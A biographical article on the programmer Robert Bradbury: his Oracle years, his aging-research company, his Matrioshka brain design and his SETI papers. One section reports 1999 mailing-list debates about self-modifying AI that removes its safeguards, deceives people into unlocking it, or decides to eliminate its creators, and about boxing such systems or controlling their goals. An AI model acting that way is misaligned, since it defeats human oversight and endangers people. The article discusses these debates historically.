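# Robert Bradbury: career, aging research and writing on the limits of computing

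## From Oracle to Aeiveos: software and aging research up to 1997

Robert J. Bradbury (1956–2011) was an American programmer who worked at the database company Oracle in its early years, founded a company to study the biology of aging, and later wrote about the physical limits of computing and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. His best-known idea is the Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer that would run on nearly all of a star's energy. He took up that subject in 1997, at about forty, after careers in software and aging research.

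Much of his writing appeared among the Extropians, a transhumanist movement centred on Max More's Extropy Institute. Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and the Extropians favoured life extension, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and machine intelligence. They debated these subjects on an email list called the Extropians list, later renamed extropy-chat. Members of the movement included the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

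The few sources on Bradbury's earlier career are his own posts to the list, one newspaper report, one obituary and a few later papers. The newspaper report, Marshall's *Oracle's Ellison seeking Fountain of Youth* (2001), ran in the *San Jose Mercury News* and is mostly about Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive. The obituary, Dvorsky's *Remembering Robert Bradbury* (2011), is by a futurist writer who knew and admired him. The rest is Bradbury's own account, most of it written years after the events, and one of its dates cannot be right.

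### Oracle

Marshall's article describes Bradbury as a Harvard dropout and an early employee at Oracle, but gives no dates. Three weeks after it came out, Bradbury posted *CORRECTIONS* (2001), a long list of its errors. He did not dispute either description, which mildly supports them. He added that he had most contact with Ellison between 1982 and 1987.

Oracle was then a very small company. It began in 1977 as a consulting business and turned to relational databases, which hold data in tables that a user can search with a general query language. Its first customer for the product was the CIA, in 1979. In the Computer History Museum's *RDBMS Workshop* (2007), a recorded discussion among veterans of Oracle and IBM, Ken Jacobs recalled that the firm had twelve people when he interviewed and that he joined in 1981 as employee number 18. Mike Humphries, who arrived in 1984 as number 130, put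 the business at $12 million then. Jacobs also said that Oracle doubled in ten of its first eleven years. Doubling 18 every year from 1981 gives 144 by 1984, close to Humphries's 130, so a programmer who started in 1982 would have joined a staff of a few dozen. It is a guess that Bradbury started that year, based only on its being the first he mentions.

In a firm of that size an ordinary programmer could know the chief executive well. Jacobs remembered Ellison taking part in the weekly meetings about bugs and driving many of the technical decisions, and Humphries remembered the co-founder Bob Miner grumbling in 1984 that Ellison still listed himself as a developer. Bradbury's claim to five years of regular contact with Ellison is therefore easy to believe, though we can infer little about his rank from it. His job remains unknown, since neither Marshall nor Bradbury gives a title and Dvorsky's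 obituary doesn't mention Oracle. In those years Oracle's developers rewrote the database in the programming language C and moved it onto one make of computer after another, but it is not known whether Bradbury worked on either task.

### The 1991 theory of aging

According to Dvorsky, by 1991 Bradbury saw aging as a problem that people could solve and had developed a theory of it. Dvorsky summarizes the theory in half a sentence, saying that aging involves genetic defects, poor biological programming and insufficient repair mechanisms. He neither quotes the theory nor names a publication, so it is unclear what Bradbury meant by these terms.

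A genetic defect is an inherited fault that causes disease or decline. Insufficient repair means that cells fix only some of the damage to their DNA and proteins, so the rest builds up over the years. "Poor biological programming" is vaguer, and probably refers to an idea from evolutionary biology that George Martin, a pathologist at the University of Washington, explained at a Seattle conference in 1997. As Tames reported in *Biotech Anti-Aging Conference* (1997), Martin argued that natural selection acts strongly on young, reproducing animals and more and more weakly on older ones. A gene that helps early in life and does harm later will therefore spread, and selection will not correct the later harm. On this reading, the body's programming is poor because it supports reproduction but does little to maintain health afterwards.

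None of this was new in 1991. Ten years earlier Gensler and Bernstein's review *DNA damage as the primary cause of aging* had gathered evidence that long-lived species repair their DNA better, and that people or animals with inherited faults in repair may age faster. Any originality in Bradbury's theory lay in how he combined the parts, or in his insistence that engineers could do something about them.

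Dvorsky goes further, writing that the work was a precursor to Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), the British researcher Aubrey de Grey's programme to undo the damage of aging after it has occurred. In *A Glance at the Russian Network for Longevity Science* (2014), the advocacy site Fight Aging! described the SENS researchers as the only group with a plausible plan for rejuvenation, while others would only slow aging.

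"Precursor" can mean that Bradbury had a similar idea first, or that de Grey built on it. Bradbury may have had a similar idea first, since de Grey told Deigin in the interview *Dr. Aubrey de Grey* that he took up aging in the early 1990s, and he published SENS only in the following decade. But Dvorsky's three terms describe causes of aging, while SENS is a list of repairs, and many biologists who agreed about the causes never proposed the repairs. Dvorsky points to no letter, meeting or citation showing that de Grey built on Bradbury's idea, nor to an acknowledgement in de Grey's own books or papers, which would settle the matter.

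A theory that Bradbury posted to the list much later, *AGING: New Theory* (2004), gives some idea of how he thought about remedies. It starts from the free radical theory, which holds that reactive molecules, many of them by-products of the cell's energy supply, damage the cell from within. Bradbury assumed that medicine could do little about these molecules because the body also uses some of them. He argued that the genome becomes corrupted over time, cells age faster and faster, and function declines exponentially. In the version that Fight Aging! published as *Robert Bradbury's Grand Unified Theory of Aging* (2004), he could imagine two remedies. One was better DNA repair, perhaps copied from long-lived species or from *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium unusually good at rejoining broken DNA. The other was to make more of the damaged cells self-destruct while stem cells replaced them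 faster.

The second remedy resembles SENS because it clears out damage and renews the tissue. The first is closer to prevention. But by 2004 de Grey's programme was already in print and Bradbury followed the field closely, so the resemblance could just as well have come from de Grey and is not proof of what Bradbury thought in 1991.

### Aeiveos and its partnership with Tako Ventures

Bradbury founded Aeiveos Corporation in 1992 to work on aging. According to Marshall, the name comes from Greek words for "forever" and "young". Aeiveos Corporation and Tako Ventures, Ellison's private venture fund, later formed a partnership called the Aeiveos Sciences Group (ASG). Bradbury does not say when. According to his corrections, Ellison's support went indirectly to the partnership, and Aeiveos Corporation itself never received any money from him.

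Bradbury presumably funded the first company himself. He never says so outright, but in the same post he compares Ellison's giving with "my previous investments (on a net worth basis)", and claims that to match them Ellison would have to spend ten times the budget of the US National Institute on Aging for a decade. By Bradbury's own figures, that is several billion dollars a year, a large part of even Ellison's fortune. Taken literally, the comparison means Bradbury had put most of his wealth into aging research. Oracle shares are the obvious source of the money, since he was an early employee and the company went public in 1986, but nobody confirms this.

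Bradbury also thought he had probably started Ellison's interest in aging. He wrote that during their years of close contact, Ellison had a strong interest in science but never spoke of aging as such. Marshall, however, cites a 1997 biography of Ellison in which Miner's daughter Nicola recalls that her father and Ellison "were both into living forever". The two recollections may concern different years. Ellison certainly learned about biology from other people too, including the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, who told Marshall that Ellison had once spent two weeks in his laboratory handling bacterial DNA.

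ASG's laboratory and computing work is known only in outline. The trade magazine Start-Up listed the company under genomics and drug discovery tools in *Aeiveos Sciences Group LLC*, and reported that it was combining genomics (the study of an organism's whole set of genes) with bioinformatics (the use of computers to analyse biological data). This was a natural place to begin for a founder who came from a database company. Marshall adds that Aeiveos studied the genes of centenarians.

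Such a study assumes that if some people reach 100 partly because of their genes, then variants more common in them than in other people may protect against aging, and a drug might imitate the effect. Most of the field was studying short-lived animals instead. At the Seattle conference, as Tames reported, Thomas Johnson of the University of Colorado described nematode worms in which a single-gene mutation raised life expectancy by 65 per cent and maximum lifespan by 110 per cent. Johnson hoped to find candidate genes in worms first and then test them in humans. Starting with centenarians avoids the uncertain step of applying worm results to humans, but it rules out controlled experiments, because researchers cannot breed people or alter their genes for a study.

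It was also early for this kind of work. Glenna Burmer of LifeSpan BioSciences, a Seattle firm in the same business, told the 1997 conference that the public databases held complete sequences for only about a tenth of human genes, and that researchers had linked only about one in twenty of those to a disease. She put the total at 100,000 genes, about five times the present count. In the mid-1990s, anyone comparing centenarians with other people had to choose a few genes in advance and hope the important ones were among them.

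Bradbury names three members of ASG's Scientific Advisory Board: the molecular geneticist Jan Vijg, the zoologist Steve Austad, and George Martin, whose account of the evolution of aging appears above. The board had other members, whom he does not name.

Some of the work may have taken place in Russia. In a December 2002 list post, *Re: looking for some info on this life extension researcher*, Bradbury mentioned a man named Leonid who "used to do some work for me" when Bradbury was doing research in Moscow. This was almost certainly Leonid Gavrilov, who by 2002 had a website at the University of Chicago. In another post, *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains* (2004), Bradbury wrote that he had extensive Russian experience before he turned to star-sized computers, so at least some of that experience dates from before about 1997. He does not give the years, institution or purpose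 of the research, or say whether Aeiveos paid for it.

Marshall, citing unnamed "observers", writes that the venture's profits proved elusive without a basic scientific breakthrough. Bradbury answered that the plan had never promised profits within the time that investors normally allow. He had written it for someone like Ellison, who could afford many years of research.

Other companies in the field faced the same long wait. BioWorld reported that Jouvence Pharmaceuticals, a San Diego start-up that began in March 1995 and was also looking for genes linked to aging, expected to need ten to twelve years to bring a product to market. Burmer said that finding a drug by traditional methods usually took ten to fifteen years and cost $100 million to $300 million. But these companies had something to sell in the meantime. Jouvence planned to use its collection of genes to form alliances with larger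 firms, LifeSpan offered drug targets for others to develop, and Geron, a California company working on cell aging, had just launched a laboratory test. Bradbury describes nothing comparable at ASG. Its plan depended on the patience of one investor, Tako Ventures, which chose not to continue in late 1997.

By then ASG should have had results to report. Yet neither Bradbury nor Marshall mentions a paper, a patent or a candidate drug, and neither gives the number of centenarians in the study or any result from it. Bradbury was publicly defending the company in his corrections, so he would probably have cited a discovery if he had one. But small companies often keep early findings to themselves, so these omissions are only weak evidence that ASG found nothing.

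### The newspaper report and Bradbury's reply

Marshall's article went online late on 28 April 2001. The next day a subscriber alerted the Extropians list in a post titled *Larry Ellison article mentions Extropy*, and on 1 May another posted the full text. Bradbury discussed the article privately with More and one other member before replying on 19 May. He began by rebuking the second subscriber for not asking the Extropians in the story whether it was accurate.

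The two accounts differ less over the founding than Bradbury's tone suggests, since Marshall also names Bradbury as the founder of Aeiveos. According to Bradbury, Marshall's mistake was to confuse two organisations and treat Aeiveos as one of Tako's investments. The distinction hardly matters to a newspaper reader, because Ellison's fund was paying for research done under the Aeiveos name. It matters more when Marshall reports unnamed critics as saying that Ellison put Bradbury, who had "little knowledge of the field", in charge of the company. As its founder, Bradbury would not have needed Ellison to put him in charge.

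Bradbury wrote that for about 86 per cent of ASG's working life he had the right to appoint the majority of its board. If so, Ellison was not running the partnership through him. But a board majority gives limited control when the other partner provides the funds, and Bradbury does not explain what changed during the remaining 14 per cent.

Bradbury's account leaves the order of events at the end of the partnership unclear. He states that he initiated the termination, and a few paragraphs later that Tako decided in late 1997 to stop investing in ASG. These could both be true. Tako may have stopped investing first, leaving Bradbury to dissolve a partnership that no longer had a purpose, or Bradbury may have pulled out first and given Tako its reason to stop. Marshall does not say who ended it, and nobody from Tako has given an account. Ellison and Oracle declined to comment for the article.

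Johnson, the worm geneticist, made the sharpest criticism. He told Marshall he found it intriguing that Ellison, so astute about computer engineering, was funding the company and yet "ignored people who knew what was going on in the field". Bradbury replied that the advisory board included leading researchers. He attributed the remark to "sour grapes", writing that Johnson had been trying to reach Ellison to ask for money himself around the time the partnership ended.

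Both men had a stake in the dispute. Johnson was well regarded, as his place at the Seattle conference shows, but he did not say whose advice Ellison had ignored or what ASG should have done differently. Bradbury's answer about the advisers is partly convincing, because Martin, Austad and Vijg knew the field, but he does not say whether ASG followed their advice. His explanation of Johnson's motive is supported only by his own word, and even if true, it would not make the criticism false. In 2004 Bradbury wrote of "my education in microbiology", which suggests that "little knowledge of the field" was too harsh, though he did not say where he studied it or for how long.

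Bradbury got a date wrong in one of his corrections, which bears on how far to trust the others. Marshall had written that Ellison pretended Miner, who died of cancer at 52, was not ill or would not be ill for long. Bradbury called this completely wrong and said that both men had been investing in cancer drug companies that might have saved Miner. He also recalled urging Miner to consider cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of later revival, and dated the talk to "sometime between late 1996 to mid 1997". Miner died in November 1994, so although the conversation may well have happened, Bradbury dated it at least two years too late. Jacobs made a similar mistake at the 2007 workshop, where he thought Miner had died about ten years before.

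Bradbury said he was unsure of the date of that talk, but he expressed no such doubt about founding Aeiveos in 1992 or losing Tako's money in late 1997, so those two dates are probably more reliable. They still depend on his memory, and he could most easily have made an error in the order of events in 1997, which a mistake of a few months could change. Marshall's newspaper account also contains an error. It gives Ellison's age as 55 and his birth year as 1944, but someone born in 1944 would have been at least 56 in April 2001.

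Ellison remained interested in aging after he gave up on ASG, and set up the Ellison Medical Foundation, which gave grants to academic scientists. By January 2001, Marshall reported, it was spending $45 million a year, $20 million of it on aging and the rest on infectious disease. Bradbury thought the foundation was paying for research similar to ASG's, and wrote that the reason for the change "remains a mystery to me". One likely reason is that a foundation does not need to earn money. It could support scores of laboratories until government or venture capital took over, as Marshall describes, without relying on a single company's plan.

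The Ellison Medical Foundation was also more cautious. Its executive director was Richard Sprott, who had run the biology of aging programme at the National Institute on Aging, and Lederberg sat on its scientific board. Some of Marshall's sources said that the two men had restrained Ellison, and Bradbury agreed with the newspaper on this point. He called Sprott a "deathist", an Extropian insult for someone who accepts death as natural, and thought Lederberg had mixed feelings about longer lives. But the foundation also listed George Martin, who had earlier advised Bradbury, among its scientific advisers.

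## The Extropians list and the Matrioshka brain, 1997–2000

### Bradbury on the list

Bradbury sent his earliest known post to the Extropians list from a Moscow State University address on 16 February 1999, more than a year after Tako stopped paying for ASG. Another member, Murray, had passed on the view of several neuropathologists that everyone who lives long enough will get Alzheimer's disease, and calculated that nearly everybody who reached 115 would be demented. Murray concluded that a life-extending drug that could not get into the brain would be worse than no treatment. Bradbury (1999), in *Alzheimer's & cryonics*, broadly accepted the figures but not the conclusion. He argued that no single chemical would extend human life, because aging has more and more causes as a person gets older. He also thought the disease might damage the paths by which a brain retrieves memories but leave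 the memories intact, in which case doctors with microscopic machines might one day restore access to them. Until then he recommended cryonics as a last resort.

In the same post, he said he was a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, and a reviewer of *Nanomedicine*, a forthcoming book on its medical uses. As a student he had also known George Martin, later one of ASG's advisers, so he probably learned some of his biology at the University of Washington. This is another small reason to question the phrase "little knowledge of the field."

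No source explains how he came to join the list. He may have found it through the Foresight Institute, whose founder, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, was also a member of the list.

According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the archive of the original Extropians list holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. Bradbury posted often for at least part of that time. In the index *extropians by date* (1999), 13 of 100 consecutive messages from late October 1999 are his, on subjects including mitochondria, power sources for air-cars, radioactive decay, artificial intelligence and religion.

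Bradbury argued hard and joked a lot. In February 2000, after Jeff Davis had called himself "blunt" on the subject of cryonics, Bradbury replied in mock-medieval English that Davis had yet to earn the "crown of bluntness", and offered him an apprenticeship. He hinted at an incident at Extro 4, the Extropy Institute's 1999 conference. When another member asked about it, he explained in *Bluntness & Cryonics* (2000) that he and a Dr. Campbell had disagreed strongly about how hard it would be to augment the human genome with biotechnology. He also shared reading material. In *Moravec article available* (2000), he announced that he had put online an article by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which another member had cited, and recommended it to newcomers.

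### From Jupiter brains to Matrioshka brains

The Matrioshka brain grew out of an older idea on the list, the Jupiter brain, a hypothetical computer the size of a planet. Bradbury thought Perry Metzger had most probably come up with it when the list was still private, which is hard to check because few records of that period are available. In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom recalled that early members had paid to join and could not copy posts to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the first years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young member who wrote mostly about artificial intelligence, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Max More assured him that an archive did exist, but by Newstrom's account it was unpublished.

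Jupiter brains were a familiar subject on the list before Bradbury's first known post. In October 1997 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and list regular, answered a newcomer who had noticed much talk about them and little about everyday life. A year later a member called den Otter claimed that tiny "posthumans", people changed by technology beyond recognition, would stand no chance against a Jupiter brain. Hanson replied that the fair comparison was with a group of small rivals that cost the same in total. Jupiter has a mass of about 10³⁰ grams, so a Jupiter brain might face 10³⁰ competitors of one gram each.

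Bradbury's own notes began in about November 1997, and he later recalled that he and Sandberg had both been exploring the limits of computing between 1997 and 1999. Encyclopedias date his proposal to 1997, but the earliest known use of the name is in a post of 6 July 1999. In that post, *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) called Jupiter brains obsolete and wrote that he had "christened" a better design the Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls. He expected it to come up that summer at Bioastronomy '99, a scientific conference in Hawaii. The post reads like an announcement of the name, so he probably had the idea in 1997 and named it in 1999.

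In 2004 Bradbury described the sources of the Matrioshka brain idea. They included the physicist Richard Feynman's lecture of 29 December 1959, on how much room there was for engineering at very small scales, and a paper by the physicist Freeman Dyson, published in *Science* in June 1960, that gave rise to the notion of a Dyson shell. Bradbury did not know whether Dyson had heard of the lecture, but saw that neither man had combined the two ideas. Drexler's work on molecular machines helped him combine them. So did microbiology, where one organism often lives on what another gives off, much as each shell in his design runs on heat from the shell inside it.

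He also wanted to read everything Soviet scientists had written in response to Dyson, so he went to the Lenin Library in Moscow with a Russian assistant. He gives no date for the visit, but his February 1999 post has a Moscow address, so it may have been around then. He found that some scientists in both countries had taken Dyson to mean a solid sphere. Dyson had described a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, and Bradbury used the same arrangement.

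Bradbury later recalled that the name came from something he had read about the value of a memorable label, with "black holes" as the example. He had given the same reason and example in the July 1999 post, so his memory was more reliable here than on the date of his talk with Miner.

### How the design works

Bradbury thought the Jupiter brain was too compact. An object that size would melt if it used all the power of a star. If it were nearly solid, he added, most of its energy would go into pumping coolant, because of friction over such distances. A swarm of small computers around the star avoids both problems, because each has its own radiator and the star's light is spread over a vast area.

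A swarm at a single distance wastes heat that something colder could still use, so Bradbury nested the swarms. The innermost shell absorbs starlight, computes, and radiates its waste heat outward at a lower temperature. The next shell runs on that heat and radiates at a lower temperature still, and so on. Messages mostly travel inward, where the distances are shorter. Bradbury estimated that a single shell might use about 30 per cent of the star's energy and a nest of them 80 to 90 per cent.

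The shells would also differ in material. The Extropians used "computronium" for matter arranged to compute as well as physics allows, and Bradbury expected the best kind to vary with temperature. The December 1999 post *Reversible computing & MBrains* lists titanium carbide, aluminium oxide and diamond, which withstand great heat, followed by silicon and organic materials. Each shell would orbit as close to the star as it could without overheating, to keep signal delays short. Varying the materials would let the machine use most of the elements in a planetary system, whereas a single design would soon run out of one of them.

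Bradbury wrote up the idea in a manuscript, *Matrioshka Brains*, dated 21 July 1999. He argued that progress in chipmaking, manufacturing, neuroscience and programming would together lead to machines that used the entire power output of a star, about 10²⁶ watts, and all the useful building material around it. The laws of physics would set the limit on their thought, and they would be practically immortal. When Davis praised the paper that December, Bradbury replied that it was "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation.

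In the July post he put the machine's capacity at 1,000 to 10,000 trillion times that of the entire human population. He did not show the calculation, but we can check the figure roughly by dividing the Sun's output among that many populations of six billion. Each human-sized mind would get between 6 and 60 watts, and a human brain uses about 20. The estimate therefore requires computers only about as efficient as brains, a modest assumption given that he expected molecular machinery.

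The main trade-off in the design is between temperature and size. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A shell that radiates all of it from its outer surface at 300 K, about room temperature, for example, needs a radius of about 1.7 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The heat a surface gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a shell at 30 K needs 10,000 times the area and 100 times the radius, about 172 units.

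The colder shell computes more per joule. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, so the minimum is ten times lower at 30 K than at 300 K. But a signal takes about half an hour to cross the warm shell and about two days to cross the cold one. Davis, too, had pointed out that a larger brain thinks more slowly as a whole. Bradbury agreed that growth brought diminishing returns. He had already written in July that the best layout depended on the problem. A few Jupiter brains might solve certain problems faster, while a Matrioshka brain would suit the largest ones.

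A colder shell also needs more mass. In *Planetary Dismantlement*, Bradbury (1999) assumed about one kilogram of collector and radiator per square metre. At that density, the 300 K shell weighs about two and a half times as much as Mercury. The 30 K shell weighs more than four times as much as Jupiter, and more than all the Sun's planets combined. Bradbury thought that Mercury or the Moon held enough material for all the computers, though perhaps not the right mix of elements, but he knew that radiator mass was the weak point and called it the "killer".

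This is harder to reconcile with the December post, in which the last shell would radiate at or somewhat above the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint glow left over from the early universe, at about 3 K. On his own assumption, a 3 K shell would have forty times the Sun's mass. Either the radiators would have to be far thinner or the outermost shell considerably warmer.

There is also a question of whether nesting helps at all. Suppose that every shell works as well as thermodynamics allows. The star's full power, L, passes through each shell in turn, because computing turns energy into heat without destroying it. A shell that receives heat at temperature T₁ and releases it at T₂ can turn at most the fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ into useful work. If it spends that work on erasing bits at a cost of kT₂ ln 2 each, it can erase

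(L / k ln 2) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

bits a second. The next shell, working between T₂ and T₃, adds the same expression with 1/T₃ − 1/T₂ in the last bracket. When we add up all the shells, the intermediate temperatures cancel, and the total depends only on the temperatures of the star and of the outermost shell. One perfect shell at the outermost temperature could do as much computing as the whole nest.

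This argument is simplified, but the astronomer Jason Wright treated the radiation more carefully in 2023 and also found little or no computational advantage in nesting shells. Bradbury's jump from 30 per cent to 80 or 90 therefore has to come from imperfect machinery. If the inner shell wastes most of the energy it could have used, the outer shells can recover some of the loss. Nesting also keeps part of the computing near the star, where signals have less far to go. These practical advantages depend on how good the hardware turns out to be.

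### Taking Mercury apart

Building the shells would require dismantling a planet. Bradbury favoured Mercury because it is close to the Sun and gets strong sunlight. Machines there would turn some of the planet into solar collectors and launch them, and the collectors would beam power back to speed up the digging. This growth would be exponential, so a large supply of energy at the start would make a great difference. Bradbury estimated a total time of about 11 days.

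Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, did not believe it. He accepted Bradbury's assumptions about nanotechnology and energy, but objected that Mercury's surface already receives a lot of radiation and that much more would destroy the machines on it. He suspected Bradbury of "glossing over the issue".

A rough calculation supports his claim that energy is no obstacle. Lifting all of Mercury's material away against its gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in 80 minutes. Spread over 11 days, that is only half a per cent of the Sun's output. But if just one per cent of the beamed power turned into heat at the planet's original surface, that surface would have to reach about 8,000 K to radiate it away, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun.

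In his reply of 30 July 1999, Bradbury admitted that he had glossed over the problem and suggested several ways to deal with it. Lasers tuned to a wavelength that the receivers absorb well might raise their efficiency to between 70 and 90 per cent, which would still leave far more than one per cent as heat. Some of this heat could melt the planet, making it easier to take apart. Some could leave with the cargo, which might travel as liquid rock in heat-resistant containers and cool in space. To shed the rest, he proposed enlarging the surface that radiates heat. Machines would grow tall diamond-like towers from the ground, pump coolant up them, and spread radiators between their tops, with gaps to let the power beams through.

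Bradbury's last resort was to vaporize the planet. Leitl thought this would be easy but saw no way to get all the material back. Bradbury answered that the vapour would condense on large, thin surfaces placed far enough away. Different elements would settle at different distances as the temperature fell, much as they had when the solar system formed. He calculated that collectors would have to catch about 10¹⁷ kilograms a second, and that a sphere about 100,000 kilometres in radius would spread this to one kilogram per square metre each second. Getting rid of the heat as well, using diamond-like radiators, would require a sphere of about 20 million kilometres, which would still fit inside Mercury's orbit.

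Leitl would have started with the asteroids, which have little gravity and a lot of surface for their volume. Bradbury agreed that they were easier to work on, but they get only about a tenth as much sunlight and by his estimate have less than a tenth of Mercury's mass. He conceded that nobody could tell where the bottleneck would be without real designs, and that moving the material from a sphere around Mercury to one around the Sun would be "an orbital nightmare". He responded to the objection by adopting Leitl's suggestion of launching from the tops of the towers, but he did not redo the 11-day estimate to include heat, so it accounts only for energy.

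### Machine intelligence and the future of humans

Bradbury expected that machines of this kind would think, and in the second half of 1999 he wrote several times about whether people could control them. He wrote much of this while arguing with Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI but at this time wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, before nanotechnology could destroy the world. On 4 August Bradbury replied that superintelligence was unlikely to come first, because nanotechnology would be what made it possible. He said it could be achieved without nanotechnology by running some 10²⁴ advanced versions of Merced, a chip that Intel was then developing, on the Sun's whole output. But that would take most of the silicon in Venus, and either a government programme to build self-replicating factories or a very long time.

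Half an hour later he answered Davis, who feared that the military would get hold of the first AI. Bradbury suggested an open-source project modeled on SETI@home, which used idle home computers to search for alien signals. He doubted that any government could build a machine to match the computers of a few million volunteers. But he saw that such a project would be very hard to control, since a single person could remove the safeguards and let the AI modify itself. It might then conclude that the moral course was to eliminate its creators, because nobody can guarantee that humans are trustworthy. Nobody could guarantee that other self-modifying AIs were trustworthy either, so he thought the situation would be stable only if there were just one such AI.

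He was more cheerful at the end of the month. Yudkowsky had called many members naive technophiles who thought they could take "controlled sips from a tidal wave". Bradbury wrote that he wanted to "drive" the wave, or at least ride it. He argued that people cope with things much bigger than themselves, and that they would have time to adapt even after the technology arrived, because somebody would still have to design what to build with it. He made an exception for a self-evolving AI that understood mechanical engineering. Yudkowsky was hoping to build something close to that, so Bradbury had conceded a good part of the argument.

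In October Bradbury tried to separate the dangerous kinds of AI from the harmless ones. He thought a program he wrote or evolved to filter junk mail would have no motive to dominate him. Bradbury (1999), in *AI motivations & Self-rewiring*, was also fairly relaxed about systems that people design from the top down, or let develop from the bottom up within limits. He worried about systems that develop without limits and might deceive people into removing the locks on them. Yudkowsky held that nobody could hard-wire high-level motives into an AI. Bradbury thought this depended on how people built it, and wanted a basic rule that an AI could change its own goals only with the approval of sentient beings. He wanted any attempt to change them without approval to feel to the AI like holding a hand in a fire. He did not explain how to build such a rule, or how it would withstand the person he had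 described in August, who had access to the safeguards.

Three days later, in *Preventing AI Breakout*, Bradbury (1999) proposed letting self-modifying AI develop only inside a simulated world. Yudkowsky replied the same day that people cannot outwit something smarter than they are. Bradbury himself had raised a different problem, that nobody could make every developer follow the rule.

Bradbury thought humans could change along with their machines. That same day he endorsed Moravec's suggestion that surgeons might one day replace a brain neuron by neuron with artificial parts that do the same job. He could not see how this could fail, given advanced technology, unless there was something "magical" about neurons. He did not think the procedure by itself would make anyone immortal. In December 1999 More warned the list against members who were already convinced they would live forever. Bradbury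 went further and told them that they would all die eventually, by accident if nothing else, unless they turned themselves into something distributed first.

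## Papers, talks and later ventures, 2001–2011

### Talks and conference papers

Bradbury's first talks to the Extropians were about medicine. According to the Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*, he spoke on "Paths to Immortality" at Extro 3 in San Jose on 9–10 August 1997, a few months before Tako stopped investing in ASG. He therefore knew the movement at least 18 months before his earliest known post to its list. At Extro 4 in Berkeley, on 7–8 August 1999, he spoke on "Genomes, Biobots, and Nanobots: Implications for 21st Century Medicine". John H. Campbell spoke there on engineering the genes people pass to their children, so he is probably the Dr. Campbell Bradbury disagreed with.

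By then Bradbury was also discussing the Matrioshka brain with astronomers. In July 1999 he told the list about a conversation with an expert on gravitational microlensing, the brief brightening of a star when the gravity of an unseen object in front of it bends its light. A star hidden inside a Matrioshka brain would still have a star's gravity, so Bradbury thought such machines might cause some of these events. The expert replied that if intelligent beings could rebuild star systems, "then we can't count on anything". Bradbury also asked why physicists explained the universe's missing mass by undiscovered particles when superintelligences could explain it. Matrioshka brains would be made of atoms, so they could not account for most of the missing mass, because observations of the early universe indicate that about five-sixths of all matter is not made of atoms.

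Bradbury got a better reception at the third international Optical SETI conference, held in San Jose on 22–24 January 2001. Optical SETI looks for laser signals instead of radio. *Third International Optical SETI Conference*, the SETI League's photo album of the meeting, describes his talk as a retrospective on Dyson shells, with some speculation about how observatories might detect their construction from a star's gradual dimming.

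Bradbury was more combative in the abstract published in the proceedings of the optics society SPIE. He complained that dozens of searches had concentrated on ordinary visible stars, which by definition could not be the civilisations Dyson had in mind. He wanted to review how people came to confuse Dyson's swarm with a solid sphere, since the arguments against the sphere do not apply to the swarm. He had been pressing this point since at least August 1999, when he sent the list a short account he had written for a radio journalist (Bradbury 1999, *HISTORY*). In March 2001 he asked other members to say "shell" for orbiting satellites and "sphere" only for a continuous surface.

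In *Dyson Spheres* (2020), Jason Wright called this work a good analysis of the history and endorsed its main conclusion, that the wish to collect energy is reason enough to build such a structure, whether or not anyone lives on it. However, he used "sphere" for all such structures instead of adopting Bradbury's terms.

Dimming is harder to look for than Bradbury's proposal suggests, because construction would be brief. If every star acquired a shell once in ten billion years and the work took a century, a survey of a billion stars would catch about ten in progress. It would catch far fewer if most stars never get one. Wright also points out that a partly built shell usually adds much more infrared light than it takes away from the visible.

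In a second paper in the proceedings, which he later referred to as "Life at the Limits of Physical Laws", Bradbury asked what technological life would be like once it had reached the limits set by physics. He was trying to avoid the usual arguments about how often life begins or how long civilisations last. He argued that very different civilisations would end up in a few similar forms at those limits. He expected them to think more than a trillion trillion times as much as one human and to survive for trillions of years, and thought our own civilisation might reach those limits within the century. The figure for thinking is consistent with his 1999 estimate for the Matrioshka brain.

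Bradbury made little of having spoken at the conference. That December, another member cited an SPIE meeting to support a disputed claim in biology. Bradbury replied that the organisers of his own SPIE meeting had "let *me* speak", so speaking at one was hardly a strong test of reputation.

### The 2006 paper with Milan Ćirković

Bradbury's best-known paper in a scientific journal came five years later, written with the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (*New Astronomy*, volume 11, pages 628–639) proposed a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations although the galaxy is old and large enough to have produced them. They thought recent astronomy had made the puzzle harder, because it put the median age of Earth-like planets at about 6.4 billion years, some 1.8 billion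 years older than Earth.

Bradbury's share of the paper is uncertain. Dvorsky counts it among Bradbury's most important works and attributes the arguments to him. In 2009, on Wikipedia's discussion page *Talk:Matrioshka brain*, Bradbury described it as Ćirković's paper "with my minor contributions". Bradbury's account is probably closer to the truth, though he may have been somewhat modest, because Ćirković was the first author and the astrophysics belongs to his field. The paper does cite Bradbury's manuscript for its account of why advanced civilisations might leave younger ones alone.

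The paper starts from the historian Steven Dick's principle that the improvement of knowledge and intelligence drives cultural evolution. If so, old civilisations will probably be digital and will care above all about processing information. Heat limits how much they can process. As with the shells of the Matrioshka brain, a colder computer needs less energy for each bit, so a civilisation that halves the temperature of its computers can do twice as much computing with the same energy.

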